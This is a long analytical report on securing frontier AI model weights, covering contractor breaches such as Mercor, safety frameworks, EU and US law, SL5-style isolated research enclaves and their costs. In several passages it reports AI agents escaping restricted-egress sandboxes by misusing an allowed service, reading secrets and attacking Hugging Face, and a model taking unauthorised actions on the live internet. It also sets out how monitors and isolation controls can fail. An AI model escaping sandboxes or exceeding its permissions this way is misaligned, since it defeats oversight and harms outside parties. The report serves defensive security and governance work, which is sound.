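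Press reports dated the malicious versions to March 27, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports an intruder in the company's systems from March 24 to March 30. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but the intruder had access for up to a week and downloaded data.

The amount of data taken is less certain. Lapsus$, a gang that extorts companies by threatening to publish their files, claimed to have taken up to 4 terabytes. A complaint summarised in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* breaks this down into about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. Mercor has not publicly confirmed these figures.

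If the claim is roughly right, it weakens the argument that the size of model weights protects them. Four terabytes is twice the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights at 16 bits. Moving that much data in six days takes a steady connection of about 60 megabits per second, which many homes have. A lab may watch its outgoing traffic closely enough to catch such a transfer, but it cannot assume its contractors do.

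The first lawsuit alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people. Mercor (2026) said in June that the breach affected sensitive information about only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1 percent of five million. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Mercor denies the allegations.

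The greater concern for AI labs was the exposure of their training methods. Contractors who produce training data may learn how a lab selects examples and how it wants people to grade answers, and a company that works for several competing labs may hold these details about all of them. Wired reported that the breach might have exposed this kind of information, but nobody has publicly confirmed which methods, if any, the attackers obtained.

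The labs responded differently:

| Lab | Publicly reported response |
|---|---|
| Meta | Paused its work with Mercor, then ended it after a security review |
| OpenAI | Investigated, without pausing its current projects |
| Anthropic | Had not commented publicly in early April |
| Google | Reportedly assessed the extent of the breach |

Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* describes Meta's departure, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

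Mercor also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have Mercor's experts work on the customers' own platforms. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, but the explanation is plausible, because an intruder in Mercor's systems could not have directly downloaded material that stayed on a lab's platform. A stolen log-in to that platform, however, might have given access to it.

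### Query access and custody of weights

The cases differ most in whether the developer could undo the loss:

| Case | What the partner had | What outsiders obtained | Could the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | The weights | The weights | No |
| Miqu | The weights | Compressed weights | No |
| Mythos Preview | An account for querying models | Use of the model | Yes, once it found the account |
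| Mercor | Experts' data, source code and some customer information | An unconfirmed share of that data | No, apart from replacing passwords and keys |

A contractor with only query access cannot leak a file of weights unless somebody uses that access to get further into the lab. If a contractor has a copy of the weights, one dishonest employee or compromised server may be enough to leak them. The claim that contractors are a likely route for the theft of weights is therefore plausible for contractors with a copy and much weaker for the rest.

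Four cases are too few to estimate how often either kind of partner fails, and partners that keep weights safe don't make the news. Cloud companies have run leading labs' closed models for years with no publicly known leak of the weights. But they have far more money to spend on security than a typical contractor, so their record is little guide to what would happen if a lab sent its weights to a small testing company.

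Some partners need more than query access. A lab can give evaluators deeper access while keeping the weights on its own systems, but a customer that runs the model on its own machines, as Mistral's early-access customer did, holds the weights itself.

Even when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a testing partner may endanger other people's systems without putting the weights at risk. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own hacking tests. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking had been deliberately switched off and the model had intentionally been given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

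### How common third-party breaches are

Breach figures for ordinary companies suggest that outside partners pose a serious risk. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the confirmed breaches in Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, up from 30 percent a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The share had already doubled the year before. Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches across 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). It uses data from 2025, so it excludes the Mercor breach and the misuse of Mythos.

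"Third party" is a broad term, so these figures do not mean that a stolen model has a 48 percent chance of leaving through a contractor. Tech.co's *Verizon Study*, which covers the previous edition, explains the term as including suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and IT support. Giving a supplier customer records creates a second place from which someone can steal them, whereas giving a contractor only query access to a model does not create a second copy of the weights.

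Attacks on suppliers also tend to cause many breaches at once. If one compromised tool exposes a thousand companies, a survey may count a thousand third-party breaches even though only one supplier failed. The rise to 48 percent is therefore good evidence that attackers increasingly reach companies through shared suppliers, but it does not measure how likely any one of a lab's contractors is to lose what it holds.

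### Partners as a first step towards the weights

The best objection to this reassuring view of query access is that an attack on a lab can begin with something much less valuable than weights. The Mythos case is an example, if the reports are right. Attackers went from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, and about a week after the intruder lost access to Mercor, data from the company helped a different group find an unreleased model. Mercor could honestly have considered the details about Anthropic minor, since they became useful only when combined with another contractor's credentials.

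Internal business information could help an attacker in the same way. In October 2026, researchers from an outside group called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). AiSeek reported in *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) that they reached meeting notes, Slack messages and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said that its monitoring detected some of the activity, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers did not reach source code or model weights.

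Such material could still help a spy, since messages may reveal which employees work with checkpoints and pay details may suggest who could be tempted by money. Attackers that RAND classes as OC4 or above have the time to collect this information and the staff to act on it.

The Next Web reports that during testing Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Someone with unauthorised access to such a model could also use it to look for weaknesses in the systems that guard its own weights. The forum group reportedly did nothing of the kind, but a state agency with the same access might have.

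After any of these steps, an attacker still has a lot to do, because knowing a model's address or a researcher's name does not give them permission to read the weights. There is no public case of an attacker getting from a contractor's query access to a leading lab's weights.

The LiteLLM attack could have reached weights without going through a contractor. If a lab had installed one of the malicious versions on a research cluster, the attackers might have obtained keys to the lab's checkpoint storage. Such an attack would bypass every limit the lab had placed on its partners, though no lab is publicly known to have lost weights this way.

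## Whether security frameworks and laws cover research and pilot systems

A lab whose model is stolen from a research cluster may have broken its own published policy or a law. The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test their models for and how they plan to protect those models. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in February 2026. The EU, California and New York have made parts of it compulsory.

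How far these frameworks and laws protect research and pilot systems depends on whether they cover checkpoints, test copies, and models that a lab never means to release, whether they cover contractors and insiders, and who checks that the lab complies.

### Commitments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover every publicly available model. They must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that its risks "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. The only risks that count are that the model might act against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting or that it might automate research. Models that do large-scale research entirely on their own always qualify. An internal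 model's value to a thief does not affect whether the reports must cover it.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 security protections, which are part of a set of safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard for these protections by excluding "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time.

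Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It argued that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable for weapons, but it does not cover a state or rival that wants the model for its general abilities and needs only one employee to get it.

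The 2026 policy no longer contains the detailed ASL-3 standard, and it also does not commit Anthropic to stopping those insiders. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that all developers guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. For its own models of this kind, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

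Anthropic's most relevant plans for test copies date from October 2024, and Anthropic (2026) still lists them as non-binding. Under these plans, the company would give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and would grant access only temporarily and with another employee's approval.

Anthropic will pay for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". They could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without judging whether its research cluster was secure. The policy requires outside experts to review a Risk Report itself only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that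 the system still relies largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), one of the company's two main documents, explains how it meets its legal duties. The framework's risk assessments cover released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. The security section is broader. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires several people to approve that access. It also says that it screens employees and contractors and that outside auditors examine its security controls.

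The same document says that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default". Two months later, agents escaped from sandboxes with restricted egress by misusing the one service they were allowed to reach. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still suffered the breach, because it had promised to restrict egress, not that the restrictions would prevent an escape.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, bases safeguards on a model's capabilities. According to the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability requires security controls whether or not OpenAI releases it, but requires safeguards against misuse only if it is released externally. This division is sensible because a model that customers cannot access, and so cannot misuse, can still be stolen.

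After the July breach, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising this framework. The company had already begun to apply new rules to research, and it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, released or not. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At that time, OpenAI was still developing a framework to formalize such practices.

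Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability: SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND designed SL3, but not SL2, to stop insiders. A model that reached only the weapons threshold could therefore meet Google's recommendation without protection against a dishonest employee. Anthropic openly created much the same gap. Google also describes safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments", but Delaney and colleagues note that it offers them as illustrations.

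### An outside assessment of the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. They then combined the results into four equally weighted dimensions:

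| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The score for treating risks covers protection against the theft of weights, but also safeguards against misuse and monitoring after release, so it is only a rough guide to what the labs promise on security. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent both for treating risks and overall, so most of the companies could improve a good deal by adopting one another's commitments.

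The researchers scored phrases such as "may consider" lower than firm promises, and Google DeepMind lost points for using such phrases. They also found little independent checking, with seven of the 12 companies scoring zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a lab with strong security and a vague framework would score badly. A company can also get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its figures for Anthropic do not apply to the current policy.

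### Rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to secure the models and the infrastructure they run on. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign.

The Code's chapter on safety and security contains the most specific rules on stray copies. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased parameters, the Code's term for weights, and to set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A forgotten checkpoint on a researcher's server would break these rules. OpenAI's public framework closely follows the headings of this part of the Code, but its list of measures,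 which it calls non-exhaustive, does not include a register.

The Code also requires background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and protection against models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic, which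 supported the bill, notes that these summaries are confidential.

SB 53 therefore covers internal models more clearly than the EU's rules do, but it sets no minimum standard. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer has to describe its safeguards and then follow its own description. A company can comply more easily by promising less, and the law may even discourage precise promises. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

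New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text on these points, according to Delaney and colleagues, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and test copies | Register of all storage locations | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
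| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The rules also differ on what a lab must report after a theft. Signatories of the EU Code have five days to report a serious security breach that includes the theft of weights. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. That part of the law would not apply if a state copied an unreleased model and quietly studied it. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended treating any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

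Legislators removed contractors from the California law's whistleblower protections before passing it, so people who evaluate models for an outside company have less protection than employees if they report poor security.

### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to models that a company develops solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether these exemptions cover a lab's internal models.

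The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* sets out the narrow reading of the Act, in which the duties to report incidents and secure infrastructure begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the internal research model behind most of the July attack, so it may have had no duty under the Act to report what the model did.

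The wider reading relies partly on the Act's preamble, which states that models posing systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by itself. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and supporters can argue that OpenAI's test met that description when it reached Hugging Face's production servers. But the Act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had not intended its test to leave the sandbox.

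More practically, research systems rarely hold only unreleased models. If a lab keeps a released model's weights on its research cluster, its duty to secure that model's infrastructure should extend to the cluster. A duty to report could arise in a similar way. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, that model's part in the attack could have triggered the duty even if the internal model's part did not.

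The narrow reading has clearer support in the Act's main text, but it has the odd consequence that a lab could reduce its duties by not releasing its most dangerous model. Delaney and colleagues consider the law unclear and say only that it arguably covers internal use.

### Inquiries and lawsuits after the July breach

The Commission may soon have to take a position on the exemption. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, according to Reuters. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

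California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court is known to have ruled on that claim. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. That supports the state's account of the warnings, but it is not an admission that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack or broke a legal duty.

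Other states have sought evidence from OpenAI. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company some weeks after 15 states told it to preserve its documents. A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing.

The July breach drew this attention partly because it had an outside victim. The theft of a checkpoint from a research cluster might harm nobody outside the lab for months. If the lab had no duty to report it, regulators might never find out.

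### Duties that follow the weights or begin at release

One way to close these gaps is to apply security duties to model weights wherever a lab stores them. The risk of theft begins as soon as a useful copy exists. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and a duty that began with the announcement would not have covered the model during that time.

Parts of this approach already exist. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and the EU Code organises its register around copies. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, which would include research systems.

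The case for waiting until release to apply security rules is mainly practical. Regulators can check a release date, while research produces large numbers of short-lived copies, many of little use to a thief. Inspectors verifying a register of checkpoints would need access to some of a lab's most sensitive systems, and their records would become a target for spies. The EU also has a weaker claim over a model that an American company keeps in an American data centre and never offers to Europeans, because the AI Act regulates products on the European market.

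A threshold can remove much of the regulatory burden on research. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 calculations excludes most academic research, and a law could also exempt models less capable than those already available to download, as the EU Code does. The need for secrecy doesn't justify forgoing inspections, because they can be confidential.

A duty that applied only to systems storing the weights would still miss some routes to them. For example, it might not have covered the sandbox cluster that agents took over in July, even though secrets there could have included credentials for checkpoint storage. A law based on this approach would also have to cover every system that holds credentials for the weights.

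The two approaches can also apply to different dangers. Safeguards against misuse by customers can reasonably begin when customers get access, including during a pilot, but protection against theft has to begin earlier, when the lab saves the first checkpoint worth stealing.

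## Isolating research clusters and what it costs

If a lab has to protect weights from the first useful checkpoint, it needs a way to do research on models that almost nobody can copy. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published a design for this in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues call their standard a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing, but neither company has necessarily adopted the design.

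The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will then be worth more for doing research inside the lab than for serving customers.

### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

The outer part of the design is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. At each end of a link, data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. Staff use the network only from rooms that meet the standards American agencies apply to secret material and contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

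The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain the only systems with direct access to the protected weights. Each lab decides which models are capable enough to need this protection. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and inference on those models take place inside an enclave.

Experiments conducted by AI models run outside the enclaves, but still on the isolated network. For example, a protected model inside an enclave might write code for an experiment as it looks for a better training method. The code then leaves the enclave and runs on a confined machine with limited privileges. The code may be unreviewed, but the machine holds no protected weights.

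This arrangement would have blocked the main route in the July 2026 breach, because the package service that OpenAI's agents misused would have had no internet connection. The agents could still have left one another messages on the service or attacked other machines on the network. The draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models, but it says many of the defences against states should also work against them.

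Researchers still need new data and software from outside. Under the draft, all of it stays in a separate staging area while automated tools check for poisoned training data and other hidden attacks, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers.

### Signed code and two-person approval

Only approved code may run inside an enclave. The lab tests each program and then signs it cryptographically, and the AI chips verify the signature before running the program. If someone alters the program after it is signed, the signature no longer matches. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher cannot type a command, look at the result and immediately try another.

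A signature proves only that the lab approved a program, so the protection depends on how well the lab tested whether the program is safe. The lab must also check that programs that are harmless individually cannot leak weights when combined.

Two people must approve the most sensitive actions. Each lab chooses which actions need this approval, emphasizing those that involve protected weights or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of five clearance levels. A lab can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic secret between the approvers, so that neither can act alone.

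With 20 people able to copy the weights, the earlier calculation about insiders gave a chance of about 2 percent a year that at least one would try to steal them. If a theft needs two willing people, there are 190 possible pairs. With the same illustrative 1 in 1,000 chance for each person, the probability falls to:

190 × (1/1,000)² ≈ 0.02 percent

That is about a hundred times lower, but the real improvement would probably be smaller, because one insider may recruit or deceive another, and a busy colleague may approve a request without checking it. The federal guidance the draft builds on suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also warns that requiring a second approval can be dangerous when someone has to act immediately. A lab could reasonably require two people to approve copying a checkpoint but let one person stop a dangerous experiment.

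Two-person approval is the part of the design closest to labs' existing plans, since OpenAI and Anthropic both described versions of it in 2024.

### A physical limit on outgoing data

Each weight enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. The time needed to move a file is:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits per second

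A 2-terabyte checkpoint contains 16 trillion bits. The table compares several possible limits:

| Outgoing limit | Time to move 2 terabytes | Most that can leave in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 4.5 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 450 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 45 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.5 gigabytes |
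| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 450 megabytes |

These figures assume that the limit holds, in which case the lab's staff have far longer to notice a theft. At 10 gigabits per second, the whole checkpoint could be gone before anyone responded to the first alert, while at 1 megabit per second the lab would have about six months to find and stop the transfer. Thiergart and colleagues also want labs to monitor outgoing traffic, but they regard the physical limit as the protection that remains when monitoring fails.

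The limit protects know-how much less. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could copy out a gigabyte of source code in a little over two hours.

The draft does not recommend a speed, because the right one depends on the model's size and the attackers the lab expects. RAND's example of a yearly cap is 1 percent of the size of the weights, or about 5 kilobits per second for a 2-terabyte model. That is very little for a lab that wants AI agents to do its research. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, it sends 1,600 bits per second across the boundary. RAND's cap would then allow three agents to write continuously, and a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow 625. A lab that wanted 10,000 agents writing at once would need 16 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the 2-terabyte model in under 12 days.

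Labs can reduce this conflict by sending less out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for less capable models outside to carry out. The last option uses the least bandwidth, but the weaker models may do the work less well.

### Questions the draft leaves open

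Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions that could change the design. The first is whether private companies can vet staff well enough to withstand the most capable states, or whether governments would have to help. The second is whether anyone can develop reliable screening for hostile data. The third is whether long-distance connections can be made secure against such states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

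An appendix lists more practical questions. It is unclear whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, since current commercial chips do not meet all the requirements. It is also unsettled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Other open questions are how much assurance a lab provides by certifying its own facilities, and how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

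Most of these questions concern whether the design would stop theft by a leading state. A lab worried mainly about criminals or a dishonest employee could adopt signed code, two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data without waiting for the answers.

### OpenAI's controls after July 2026

OpenAI has chosen a less drastic form of isolation, described in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company assumes that attackers will sometimes take over an experiment, a service or a whole machine, and aims to stop them from getting any further.

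OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to a tightly controlled list of destinations. It already used such a list in 2024, so the more important change is to indirect routes, such as shared services and private network links. High-risk experiments are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another system, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web material for specific tasks. OpenAI is also trying to prevent experiments from changing their own network restrictions.

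OpenAI now requires untrusted code written by models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Code in a virtual machine generally has more difficulty reaching the underlying computer than code in a container, because a virtual machine has its own operating system. The sandbox and the cluster each have a separate layer of network isolation. The second layer helps only if an attacker cannot use the same flaw or credential to defeat both, as could happen with a shared service. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

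OpenAI will apply the same basic monitoring of permissions, network traffic and cluster management systems to all its research environments. It is also adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. It is building tools to halt all evaluations of a particular kind at once.

Responders should now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the first alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But that alert came from a different kind of monitoring tool, and the new rule would have helped only if somebody had treated the alert as severe.

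OpenAI also listed "further controlling access to model weights" among its changes in August, without giving details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close its storage comes to a weight enclave. The other measures are easier to compare:

| | SL5 draft | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | None | Approved destinations, with stricter rules for high-risk work |
| Code written by models | Confined machines outside the enclaves | Virtual machines inside two layers of network isolation |
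| Large outgoing transfers | Hardware limits the speed at the enclave's boundary | Monitoring looks for unusual volumes on approved connections |
| Status | Preliminary draft | Partly in place in August 2026 |

OpenAI's approach leaves researchers some useful connections, but its staff have to keep every exception and firewall rule correct as experiments change. The company plans to test those boundaries continuously with its own models, which should find some mistakes sooner but may overlook the same weaknesses as the people who designed the system.

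### Anthropic's restrictions and prototypes

After its own hacking tests went wrong, Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people with permanent access to systems that hold weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Blocking traffic by default limits where data can go but not how much can leave, so a lab also needs a bandwidth limit if some of its approved connections are fast enough to carry a checkpoint.

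The new rules also apply to outside organisations that test unreleased models with weakened safeguards against hacking. These organisations must use sandboxes with no internet access by default and verify the isolation before every test. That check addresses the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's own incidents.

Anthropic has also explored something closer to the SL5 design. It built prototypes of its main research workflows on systems cut off from outside networks and ran real work on them to find out how much the isolation would reduce productivity. It put less effort into the matching physical security, so the prototypes are better evidence of the burden on researchers than of resistance to a state attacker. The company plans to run inference in isolated environments soon.

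### What tighter security has cost so far

When OpenAI disclosed the July breach, it said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the vulnerabilities. It stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

The disruption lasted well beyond the first repairs. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. Many experiments with its upcoming Astra model also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

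Monitoring is a permanent expense. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely. At that rate, a lab with a fixed supply of processors could run about 17 percent less inference. Investigating the breach was a one-off expense. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put its computing cost at between $4 million and $15 million, which is small beside the cost of training a leading model.

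Without a breach forcing it to, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the explanation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He considers the delay a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

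Security also takes skilled people away from other work. Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company later moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to other projects, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

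These examples show that tighter security can delay research by weeks, but not how much of the delay came from isolating research clusters. OpenAI was also improving its monitoring and checking its models' behaviour during the pause, and Anthropic has not said how much of its six weeks went to security and how much to alignment. Both companies also had some reason to emphasise their sacrifices, OpenAI because it had just suffered a breach and Anthropic because Amodei was arguing for slower development across the industry.

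### Whether planning ahead reduces the cost

To address the cost problem, the SL5 group proposes that labs start preparing early. Thiergart and colleagues argue that labs cannot add secure buildings and chips at short notice, because chipmakers need years to develop new security features. If labs prepare now, they should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. The group wants labs to keep that option without requiring every lab to work under SL5 restrictions today.

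OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. Much of its disruption came from rebuilding research systems while experiments waited to use them. If secure systems had already existed, it could have moved the experiments with less delay.

But planning can more easily ease the change than reduce the burden of working under the new rules. Researchers in a weight enclave would still have to wait for tests and signatures, even if the lab had built it early. The draft neither estimates this burden nor promises that it would be small. It says that it takes competition and the speed of innovation into account, and it expects labs to find ways to adapt the measures to AI research. Results from prototypes like Anthropic's would be better evidence than either side's expectations.

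A lab that isolates its research pays the full cost and may fall behind a less careful competitor, while much of the benefit goes to people whom a stolen model might harm. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked partnerships between government and AI companies sixth in importance. Public money could pay for secure facilities, but it could not make up for months of delay that let a rival get ahead.

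### Distributed training, safety research and outside scrutiny

The objection about distributed training has the clearest support, because Thiergart and colleagues raise it themselves. A lab may want to train one model across several data centres, whose processors have to exchange updates frequently. The draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and they accept that this could make such training infeasible.

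They suggest, as a speculative example, that sites might exchange updates once a day by courier. Carrying 2 terabytes a day is equivalent to a steady connection of about 185 megabits per second, so the volume is manageable. The delay is the problem, because each site would have to train for a day without the others' results. A lab could avoid this by training at one site, if that site had enough power and space.

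Safety research would suffer in a different way. Interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to examine next, and the ban on interactive coding would slow each step. They also could not easily move the work out of the enclave, because exporting a model's activations would be slow. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 values of 2 bytes for every token, the activations for one token would total 3.2 megabytes and take about 26 seconds to export at 1 megabit per second. Exporting them for a 1,000-token conversation would take about seven hours.

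Labs can limit this harm by studying less capable models outside the enclaves, although the results may not apply to the most advanced ones. They can also give safety work priority, as OpenAI did after the July breach when it moved safety and alignment experiments to its new systems first. Strict isolation therefore need not slow safety research more than other research, as long as the lab decides to protect safety work.

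Outside scrutiny also depends on how a lab controls access to its research clusters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance would need a constant escort in the secure rooms, and the lab would log everything they did. Evaluators working under these rules might find it harder to follow an unexpected lead or speak privately with staff who had concerns.

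The lab would also control the clearances, which could give it influence over who examines its work. An evaluator who only queries a model would notice little difference, since questions and answers need little bandwidth. Someone investigating how the lab trained the model, or whether its enclaves were secure, would need much more bandwidth. Before closing the network, a lab could clear several independent evaluators chosen by an outside body.

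## What should happen when a pilot ends

Isolation and monitoring protect a pilot while people are working on it. When it ends, the staff move to other projects, but the accounts, secrets, copied checkpoints, logs and network openings they created remain until someone deals with them.

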